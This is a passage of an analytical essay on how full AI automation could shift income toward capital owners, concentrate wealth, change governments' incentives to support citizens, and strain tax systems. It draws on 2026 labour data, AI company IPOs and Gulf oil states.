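Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but thinks reaching 100% requires much stronger assumptions. Capital would have to keep growing forever, and people only keep investing while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to spend their money. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

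Bond and Kremens assume that capital clears this hurdle, so Albrecht has found a real gap in their argument. But a chip loses value because next year's chip is better or cheaper, not because it wears out, so the total supply of compute can keep growing while investors write off their old hardware. Land or energy shortages seem to me a more likely reason for returns to fall, and Albrecht mentions those too.

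He describes a second route to a labour share of zero, in which capital and labour are perfect substitutes and human work becomes worthless. But perfect substitution need not make work worthless. In Restrepo's formula for output, people and compute are perfect substitutes, at least in the work machines do, and the wage is still above zero because a worker saves some compute. The labour share goes to zero only if compute keeps growing, so Albrecht's doubts about endless growth apply to this route as well.

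The difference between a labour share of 20% and one of zero may not matter much to most households, because at 20% owners would already receive four-fifths of all income.

### Pay and jobs in late 2026

The labour share in US businesses outside farming fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

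Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while hourly compensation rose by only 0.7% after inflation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. Capital starting to replace labour could produce this pattern, but so could weaker competition or an ordinary boom in profits. The labour share was already falling slowly long before modern AI. In Bond and Kremens's data, it shrank by 0.17% a year between 1970 and 2019. At that rate, it would take about 400 years to halve.

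Mass unemployment has not arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest fall in unemployment to people leaving the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The number of people outside the workforce who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, which suggests that most of those who left did so for reasons such as retirement, not because they lost out to machines and gave up looking.

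Pay is weaker than employment. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%. (The 0.7% gain in compensation is consistent with this because it covers a slightly earlier period and includes benefits.) Falling real wages and low unemployment don't fit easily with the expectation that AI's effects will appear first as lost jobs.

Economists expect fairly modest changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots that could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that case, their median forecast was for the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when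 they did not assume rapid progress. They expected the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or some 10 million lost jobs.

Those forecasts seem inconsistent with the models. If robots could do nearly everything by 2030, Restrepo's economy would grow as fast as people could build chips and power stations, and I doubt that would be only 3.5% a year. In their written explanations, many of the economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Some noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 after rapid progress. I trust their forecasts for the next few years more than those for 2050, because the past is a good guide only while production still depends on human workers.

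### Who gets the capital share?

None of these models establishes who would own the capital. In Restrepo's model, income goes to the owners of compute, who could be everyone, a few families or the machines themselves. Bond and Kremens assume that one group of people is better at investing than the other.

Suppose output is 70 times what it is now and the labour share is 1%. If everyone owned an equal part of the capital, nearly everyone would live comfortably on the income from it. If most people owned nothing, they would have to share the 1% that goes to labour. Their combined income would still equal 70% of today's output, more than all workers earn now, but the owners would have 99 times as much.

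## Would a few humans own nearly everything?

Trammell and Patel, writing in December 2025, expect most of the income from the machines to go to a small group of humans. Without heavy taxes on capital, they argue, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Within that group, it will belong to those who save the most and invest for the longest term. They argue that the falling labour share would first make income as unequal as wealth already is, and that other forces would then make wealth even more unequal.

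### How unequal wealth is today

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population shared all the wealth equally and everyone else had none, the Gini would be 0.75. If only a tenth shared it, the Gini would be 0.9.

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is rather uncertain, because they originally gave 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and changed it after the report went offline. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

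Shares in listed companies are more concentrated than other wealth. In 2023, American households held them as follows:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Portion of household-owned listed shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

These numbers imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount. The true figure must be higher, because the richest 1% own unequal amounts. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of these shares, then in a country of 340 million people the richest 1% would gain about $160,000 each and the poorest half about $60 each.

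The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which may turn out to be a poor investment. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of the price is for land apart from its location. Most of it is for the building, which robots could replace cheaply, or for being close to other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less important. Location may matter more than they expect, since people would still compete for the best neighbourhoods, but most poor households don't own homes there.

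If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because company shares would probably gain far more value than ordinary houses, the Gini could be more like 0.95. It would stay at that level if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no unusual luck.

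### Saving more and earning more

Under full automation, inequality would keep growing as long as some families saved more than others, and the rich already tend to save more. Wages would no longer rise to offset it.

Suppose two families each own $1 million of machines that return 30% a year. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 27% a year. The other saves 80% and grows by 24%. After 50 years the thriftier family has $155 billion and the other has $47 billion, a ratio of about 3.3. After 200 years the ratio is about 120. With a 5% return, the ratios would be only 1.3 and 2.6.

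The thriftier family has to live on less to build its lead. It spends $30,000 in the first year, while the other family spends $60,000, and its spending takes 29 years to catch up.

The ratio between the two fortunes grows slowly compared with the fortunes themselves. At these rates, the thriftier family's wealth would have to grow ten-billion-fold before it was ten times as rich as the other. Energy or materials might run short long before that, so small differences in thrift may never matter much. But a family that started with the same $1 million and saved only 20% of its income would have about $18 million after 50 years, roughly 1/8,400 of what the thriftiest family would have. A family that started with no capital and earned no wage would still have nothing.

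Large investors also tend to earn higher returns, because studying an investment costs about the same whether they put in $10,000 or $10 billion. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. If both families saved 90% but one earned 30% a year and the other 25%, the first would be six times as rich after 50 years, a larger gap than the difference in saving produced.

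AI might narrow this gap by giving everyone good financial advice and making it cheaper to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel allow for this but doubt that the gap would close entirely. Good advice doesn't help much if small investors can't buy the best investments.

### Growth inside private companies

Much economic growth comes from young companies that expand very fast, usually before they list on a stock exchange. Until they list, only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

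Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A company may not want to publish the details of its technology, and small investors who can't inspect it will offer less for a share than large investors who can. Extreme inequality would make listing even less attractive. Companies accept the drawbacks of listing because it gives them access to many people's savings, but they would have little reason to do so if a few people had nearly all the money.

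Today, fast-growing companies also help break up old fortunes, because some founders start without much money. If AI systems did the work of founders, the new fortunes would go to whoever already owned the AI. That would remove one of the main ways people become rich without being born rich.

To illustrate how private investments exclude ordinary savers, they wrote that an American retirement account couldn't invest directly in Musk's AI company xAI, but the Sultan of Oman could. The example was out of date within six months, because xAI became part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026.

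### Who owns the leading AI companies?

SpaceX raised about $75 billion at a valuation near $1.77 trillion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). The new investors therefore got only about 4% of the company, and Musk kept control.

Many ordinary savers will own shares in AI giants like SpaceX without choosing to, because they invest through index funds, which buy every company on a standard list. ABC News' *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (2026) explains that Nasdaq changed its rules so that some huge companies could join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days. The S&P 500 still requires a year of trading and recent profits, and SpaceX lost $4.9 billion last year. Officials from pension funds for teachers, firefighters and other workers complained to SpaceX about how much power Musk would have, since their index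 funds might make them shareholders anyway.

The funds may also be overpaying. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half its $1.77 trillion valuation at listing. Even if Morningstar is wrong, the savers missed the company's growth before it listed.

Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other percentages are estimates based on the number of shares. A special share gives the founders a majority of the votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

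| | Part of Anthropic owned | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Seven co-founders | About 13% | 50.1% |
| Buyers of the newly listed shares | About 7% | One vote per share, but never a majority |

Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic shares now worth about $308 billion, and they made nearly all of that gain before the public could buy. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million shares. At the listing price, each founder's shares are worth $20 billion. The founders have promised to give most of it away.

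In October, Anthropic was considering reserving up to a fifth of its IPO for individual investors, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). Even the full fifth would have been about 1.5% of the company.

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June but said the listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It had already raised about $3 billion from individual clients of three large banks. *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (Axios, 2026) puts the whole funding round at $122 billion and the company's value at $852 billion, so those individuals bought about a third of 1% of the company. OpenAI's finance chief acknowledged that this route was only for wealthy people, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise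 tests how much AI hype money can buy*. Others could buy a little through funds run by the investment firm ARK.

So ordinary savers got access to AI companies sooner than Trammell and Patel implied, but late in the companies' growth and with almost no control. They also own some AI indirectly, because most index funds hold Amazon and Google. That spreads the gains only as widely as share ownership, and the poorest half of Americans own 1% of the shares.

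### Countries and children that start with little

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could make their many workers much more productive by importing existing machines and methods from elsewhere. Under full automation, having more workers would no longer be an advantage. If one country had $200,000 of capital per person and another had $5,000, and both earned the same rate of return and saved the same fraction of their income, the first would stay 40 times as rich. A company might still build a robot factory in the poorer country, but most of the income would go to its owners abroad.

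Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they might not receive much more than 5% for a long time. A country's resources may also belong to foreigners, who own about half of those in South Africa. But Trammell and Patel expect the 5% share to rise if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world, which would help any country that still owned its land.

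Today, young people without an inheritance can save part of their wages and own some capital by the time they retire. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents had, how much of it they passed on, and how many children they divided it among. If people also lived much longer, their children might wait a century to inherit.

Heirs have often spent family fortunes. If they did so under full automation, neither they nor their descendants could earn the money back. Rich families would therefore have more reason to use trusts, which can pay descendants an income while preventing them from spending the capital.

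Dividing a fortune among children would slow its concentration. In the example of the two families, saving 90% rather than 80% roughly doubles a family's relative wealth in 30 years. If the thriftier family had two children in each generation and the other had one, dividing the fortune would cancel that advantage for each heir, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the families.

Charitable foundations could also accumulate a growing part of the world's wealth. American law usually requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 30% would still grow quickly. The OpenAI Foundation held an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year were about $41 million, or 0.02% of that. Private shares are hard to sell, so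 this may not predict its later giving. But a charity that owns a large part of the machines has a lot of influence over the economy even before it gives anything away.

### The Kelly rule

How much risk people take also affects who ends up with the wealth. Under the *Kelly rule*, named after the physicist John Kelly, an investor stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice maximises its long-run growth rate.

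Take a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. If *p* is the chance of winning and *f* is the fraction of wealth staked, the rule is to choose the *f* that maximises

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The answer is f = 2p − 1, or 20% in this case. The table shows what happens to people who make the same bet 100 times. The typical person wins 60 times.

| Fraction of wealth staked each time | Typical final wealth, compared with the start | Average final wealth, compared with the start |
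|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 7.5 times | 51 times |
| 50% | 0.03 times | 14,000 times |
| 100% | Nothing | 83 million times |

Staking everything gives by far the highest average, but only because someone who won all 100 bets would have an enormous amount of money. The chance of that is less than one in a billion trillion, and nearly everyone would be ruined. Someone who staked only 5% would be safe but would fall behind people who followed the rule.

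Trammell and Patel draw on a mathematical result showing that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time. This doesn't imply that anyone should want to invest this way, and a retired couple might reasonably prefer the 5% stake.

The rule also favours people who are already rich. Someone far behind can't catch up by following the same rule as those ahead, so they would have to take more risk and, as the authors admit, would probably go bust.

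### Would today's rich stay ahead?

Much of this had already been discussed. In an earlier essay, Rudolf Laine argued that AI would give everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and today's wealth shares would stay fixed. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubt, including that AI might kill everyone, that it might make property meaningless, and that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats much more heavily than they tax the rich today. He considers the last of these fairly likely.

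Alexander also considers what would happen if rich people had thousands of children using artificial wombs and robot nannies. That could divide some fortunes into small pieces, but he doubts it would matter much because other rich people would keep theirs whole. He is probably right, since those people would own a growing share of the total wealth.

He then imagines that investments return a thousandfold a year and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next year's $50,000. People born centuries later would be poor compared with anyone who had invested earlier. This is a good reason to expect large inequalities among ordinary people too. But investing wouldn't help them catch up with the rich, because a billionaire's $1 billion would become $1 trillion over the same year,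 which is still 40,000 times what the saver has.

Settling space might change how inequality felt. Earth has about 3,000 billionaires, and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars. If the billionaires owned planets and wanted people on them, they might compete for settlers by offering a better life, or fill the planets with their own descendants. In either case, most people might never meet anyone much richer than themselves, though it would still matter who controlled their planet.

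Alexander was more dismissive in January 2026, after Trammell and Patel's essay appeared. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and plenty for everyone. He jokes that even then, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

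The joke's serious point is that generosity would be cheap. If world output per head were 70 times today's level, a tenth of it would give every person about $100,000 a year. But the shoreline doesn't look so tiny if one sets aside annihilation, because the remaining disagreement is about whether everyone would have power as well as plenty.

### Does inequality matter if everyone is rich?

The economist Tom Holden objected that people care about inequality in consumption, not in wealth. The two can differ a lot. In the example of the two families, the thriftier one is 3.3 times as rich after 50 years but spends only about 1.7 times as much. A trillionaire who reinvests nearly everything consumes far less than their wealth would allow. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing consumption could equalise what people have to spend, but the same few people would still own the machines and have the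 power that comes with owning them.

Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Holden in *Dos Capital*. He says he'd be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now and never age, even if other people owned galaxies. He considers an income of $10 million a year perfectly acceptable in such a world, as long as people can enjoy it in peace. Patel disagrees and thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of someone like Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, even if everyone else were rich.

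Mowshowitz also cites a review of studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. That is reassuring about today's societies, but it is weak evidence about one with an income Gini of 0.95, because no country on record has come close to that level.

Mowshowitz seems right for most everyday purposes. Someone with a good home, excellent health care and plenty of free time isn't much worse off because a stranger owns a distant star. The main exception is scarce things, such as land by the sea, which a few very rich people could buy up.

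A much bigger problem is that wealth can buy political power. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says it is rational to fear that rich people will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. Graham says he could once answer that technology billionaires didn't do such things, but that all three have now happened under the current American administration. He thinks most technology billionaires still just want to work on their products.

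Mowshowitz calls this the good counter-argument, and it undermines his condition that people be safe as well as rich. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, everyone else could not strike and might have little money to oppose a law or support a rival candidate. People given $10 million a year would be comfortable only until the owners, or a government they controlled, decided to stop paying them. How much the rich consume would barely affect that decision.

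Control of an AI company can already be more concentrated than its ownership. Anthropic's seven founders own about an eighth of the company but can outvote everyone else. Outside shareholders who disagree with them can sell their shares. This arrangement might benefit the public if the founders use their votes to resist pressure for quick profits, but harm it if they or their successors use them for worse purposes.

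Mowshowitz also doubts the assumption that humans would remain the owners. If AI systems could own capital and invest it better than people, the same differences in saving and returns would favour them over even the richest families.

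## Would governments share the wealth if they no longer needed workers?

If the world economy grew to 100 times its present size while the population stayed the same, the owners of the machines could keep 99% of output, and the remaining 1%, divided equally, would still give every person about $14,400 a year. That is today's average output per person, and much more than most people now live on.

The same payment would take a tenth of all output if the economy were ten times its present size, and half if it had only doubled. A tenth is less than rich countries already spend on pensions, health care and other social programmes, which *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts at between 15% and 35% of their output.

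The calculation covers everyone in the world, although most governments look after their own citizens first. But a government with a vastly larger economy to tax could easily afford to keep its people comfortable. Whether it did so would depend on what it still wanted or feared from them.

### Why governments came to need people

Trammell and Patel draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) adds that industry made it worthwhile to teach workers to read and bring them together in cities, which made it easier for them to strike if they had no say in politics. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that fear of socialist uprisings also led advanced economies to build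 public schools, pensions and unemployment insurance.

Governments also needed soldiers. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their position in the 19th century when conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat the finest swordsmen. Rifles made ordinary men more useful to the state, but robot soldiers would make them less useful. A ruler with a robot army would also have less reason to fear that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd.

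Under full automation, a general strike would stop very little, wages would yield hardly any tax, and the army could do without recruits. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that once people lose their economic power, they will lose their political power too. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago predicts that powerful actors with general AI will "lose their incentives to invest in people". The name alludes to the "resource curse", in which some states rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens. Drago, who later expanded the argument with Rudolf Laine, expects the outcome to be settled within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work.

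Carvalho is more cautious and calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. In his scenario, the rich and powerful no longer depend on anyone else, so they have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. They might retreat into "isolated palace households". He thinks output could even shrink, in which case a 1% share would not come from an enormous economy.

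The argument that governments would stop spending on people they no longer needed as workers is strongest for spending that makes people more productive. A government that needs no engineers has no economic reason to train any. But governments have never had much economic reason to pay pensions to 85-year-olds. They do so because pensioners vote, because their children care about them, and because most people think it right. So a lot depends on whether votes would still bind a government that no longer had to worry about strikes or mutinies.

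### States that live on oil

A state funded by oil can pay its bills without much work from its citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect a state funded by taxes on AI to lose interest in its people for the same reason that some oil states have. The record of oil states is more mixed than this prediction implies.

Norway is the best case. It was an established democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or over $10,000 a person, mostly on public services. But Norway still relies on its workers and taxes them heavily, so it doesn't show what a government would do if it no longer needed them.

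Kuwait comes closer to sharing wealth with citizens whose work it doesn't need. It has three migrant workers for every Kuwaiti, according to ICWA's *Kuwait*, an essay by the artist Bryn Barnard, who taught there for five years. Citizens get free health care, housing grants and guaranteed government jobs, most of which involve little real work. Qatar has a similar arrangement, and *An AI-enabled future for Qatar and the region*, by Aboulnaga, Chawla and colleagues, describes most Qataris as under-employed in government offices.

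These monarchies share a great deal with people whose work they barely need, which is evidence against the intelligence curse, but their motives are less reassuring. Barnard says that Kuwait's emir sometimes forgives citizens' debts or gives them a year of free groceries, including in periods of social instability. This generosity seems meant to prevent unrest, and a ruler with robot police might not need to do that. The money also hasn't brought Kuwaitis secure political rights. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, and the benefits depend on citizenship.

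Some poorer exporters have too little oil per person to make everyone rich. At $70 a barrel, Kuwait's usual output of about 2.5 million barrels a day is worth over $40,000 a year per citizen. Nigeria's 1.5 million barrels a day are worth only about $170 a year per person, so even a fair government couldn't make the country rich by sharing the money. Equatorial Guinea is a more worrying example. It has few people, and at the height of its oil boom its output per person matched that of some European countries, but most of the population stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979.

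Norway and Equatorial Guinea both had plenty of oil per person, but only Norway had a government that voters could remove. This suggests that whether a government shares wealth depends more on the institutions in place when the money arrives than on the amount, though a handful of countries is too few to prove it.

### Who would be the Qataris?

Barnett and his co-authors use Qatar as a model for the future of humanity. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while only citizens can receive most welfare benefits, including a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. After full automation, they argue, all humans could live as Qatari citizens do, with trillions of digital workers and robots in place of the migrants. The authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work "as soon as possible", and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. They have an interest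 in making full automation sound attractive, but their argument could still be right.

Most people who live in Qatar are not citizens. The comparison only works if everyone can become a citizen, and Gulf states have been very selective about granting citizenship. Kuwait relied heavily on Palestinian workers for decades, and about 400,000 Palestinians eventually settled there. It expelled them after the war of 1990–91, because some had supported the Iraqi invasion, and replaced them with workers from other countries. Being needed had not protected them, since they lacked political rights and others could do their jobs. This weakens the pessimistic argument's assumption that useful people have power, but it offers little reassurance about how governments would treat people they no longer needed.

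Migrants could lose their wages to automation without receiving a share of the wealth it creates. Dawn's *AI and the UAE* warns Pakistani readers that Gulf rulers see migrant labour as a problem and may use AI to solve it. A worker who went home to Lahore would have no claim on the machines that replaced him in Dubai. Gordon's *UBI and Immigrants* also warns that in other rich countries, a basic income for citizens alone could leave non-citizens doing the hard and dangerous jobs. Full automation would eliminate those jobs too, leaving non-citizens with no wages and no basic income.

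### Reasons to expect sharing anyway

Barnett and colleagues point out that social spending in developed countries has risen for a century, from less than 10% of output. They also argue that the rich have only a modest influence on politics, because otherwise they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. Both points are true of societies that needed workers, but the pessimists would also expect generous welfare states in such societies. The trend is therefore weak evidence about what governments would do once they no longer needed workers.

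Transfers to people who can't work are better evidence of how governments would treat people whose labor they didn't need. Trammell and Ho note that nearly every developed country pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Pensions may partly reflect self-interest, because younger voters expect to grow old. But self-interest doesn't explain as well why rich countries also support people disabled from birth.

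They also explain how such a system could sustain itself. Rich people's taxes pay for the courts and police that enforce the law, so if one rich person evades tax, the others in effect organise to stop it. Each keeps paying because the rest would punish anyone who didn't. This arrangement doesn't require the recipients to work. But it can also break down if enough of the powerful decide together to change it, and the recipients would have little say.

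Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. At present, taxing surgeons too heavily may lead them to work fewer hours or deter people from training as surgeons. Under full automation, taxes would have no human effort to discourage. People also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than income from work, so voters might be readier to tax it.

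One drawback of taxation would disappear, but another would grow. When machines build more machines, the economy grows as fast as people reinvest, so a tax that reduces saving also reduces growth. This matters a lot if a government wants to equalise wealth, but very little if it only wants to collect 1% of output.

Trammell and Ho also question whether power has to come from being useful. People might instead keep power because they could do damage. Their most extreme example is "kill switches", devices that would let each citizen shut down or even destroy some of the machinery. Flipping one would be a kind of strike. But a population that can wreck the power grid is dangerous to itself as well as to its rulers, and a government that turned hostile would try to disable the switches first.

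### What would people be left holding?

Proposals for sharing wealth differ in what people would still own if the government later stopped sharing. A basic income gives people cash, and public services give them access to clinics, housing and the like. A *sovereign wealth fund* holds investments that the state owns on their behalf, while universal basic capital puts investments in their own names.

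| | What each person holds | If the government turned against them | If the companies moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A claim to the next payment | It could stop paying | The tax revenue might dry up |
| Public services | Access to clinics, schools or homes | It could close or ration them | The tax revenue might dry up |
| Public fund | A stake held by the state | It could keep the dividends | Dividends would still arrive |
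| Own capital | Shares in their own name | It would have to seize the shares | Dividends would still arrive |

Government payments and services depend on each year's budget. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so the payment came to seem almost like property. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

Owning shares is safer but still risky. People can sell them and spend the money or invest it badly, so a law might forbid them to sell more than a small part. Shares also give little control if they carry no votes, or if the founders can outvote everyone else. At a 5% return, each person would need $288,000 of shares to receive $14,400 a year. That is less than Norway's fund holds per Norwegian.

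A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give several reasons why it might not want to. Some people would save too little because they trusted the payments to continue. Wide ownership also protects everyone, not only the owners, if concentrated ownership would let a few people dominate politics. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that small investors can't.

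A public fund and individual shares also fail in different ways, so a mixture seems better than either alone. A fund can use its votes to stop a company from doing something harmful, which millions of small shareholders would struggle to coordinate. But whoever controls the government controls the fund, so it would be least useful in the case the pessimists fear.

The United States has a very small version of universal basic capital. Under a law passed in 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% return, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday. If full automation raised returns to 30%, it would grow to about $112,000, though a billionaire's fortune would grow by the same factor.

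### Raising the money

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Suppose workers start with 60% of income, the economy grows tenfold and all the growth goes to capital. If tax rates didn't change, revenue would fall by a third relative to output but still rise 6.6-fold.

That is probably too optimistic, because much of the income from capital might never count as taxable profit. American companies can often deduct the cost of new equipment at once, so a company that spends everything it earns on more robots may owe almost no tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, while five large technology companies that sell AI infrastructure or AI-based products received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Barnett and colleagues calculate that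 if the American economy were ten times larger, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year, but they assume that tax revenue would also rise tenfold, which might not happen without changes to the tax code.

Governments could tax what people consume. Korinek (2026), in *Future tax policy*, recommends taxing AI services when they reach their final users and leaving productive investment untaxed. (Anton Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no say in the article.) Such a tax works well while humans do most of the consuming. But if owners reinvested 98% of output and spent only 2% on themselves, the tax would have to take half of their spending to raise 1% of output. Korinek suggests that governments might eventually have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

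A *token tax* is a narrower version. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and companies often charge customers by the token. Under Irwin and colleagues' proposal, a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would send ten cents to the government of the country where the customer used them. Data-centre operators would check the count, so an AI company couldn't easily under-report it. Countries without their own AI companies could then collect some revenue, but not much if their people had lost their incomes and bought few tokens.

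Tokens are hard to tax because the same sentence takes a different number of them in different languages and models, and someone who runs a model on their own computers doesn't buy tokens. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one sceptic who asks, "What counts as one robot?" Others think existing taxes on income and consumption will be enough. They may be right if automation is gradual, but those taxes would need to reach income that companies reinvest.

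Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of inherited money is left over because people died sooner than they had planned for. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the living would, though much longer lives would delay the revenue.

### Capital that can leave

A tax on capital gives its owners a reason to move it. They can't easily ship a data centre abroad, but they can build the next one somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment into the other. If the investor reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital after this long:

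| Yearly return on capital | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 30% | 18 months |
| 100% | 7 months |

At a 5% return, the government would have most of a decade to notice the problem and negotiate with its neighbour. At 100%, the damage could come before the next budget. The problem would be worse if machines became obsolete quickly. If 30% of them needed replacing each year and the owner bought the replacements abroad, about half of the original stock would be gone in two years.

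Full automation would also give owners more places to locate their businesses. A company that needs skilled workers can't move to an empty island, but a fully automated one could move there, or even to international waters or space. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can easily put pressure on them. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might become too powerful to pressure.

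A tax haven could grow large even if nobody moved there. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's capital and doesn't tax returns, capital everywhere returns 30% a year, and owners reinvest all their after-tax returns. If the rest of the world taxes a third of the return and people spend the revenue, capital there grows by 20% a year while the haven's grows by 30%. After 57 years, the haven would have about half of the world's capital. If the rest of the world taxed only 1% of the return, the haven's share after 57 years would be about 1.14%.

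A tax that would keep everyone comfortable could be so low that few owners would bother to flee it, but keeping wealth fairly equal would take a tax that most of the world's governments cooperated on, and each would be tempted to cheat. Trammell and Patel care about keeping wealth fairly equal and are rightly worried, although they hope AI might help governments monitor and enforce an agreement.

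Land can't move. Taxes on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel consider this too little to limit inequality. But if the share stayed at 5% as the economy grew, a fifth of it would be enough for the 1%. A government could therefore pay a decent basic income without taxing robots. The payments wouldn't change who owns the machines or who holds the power that comes with owning them.

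### Bills and votes in 2026

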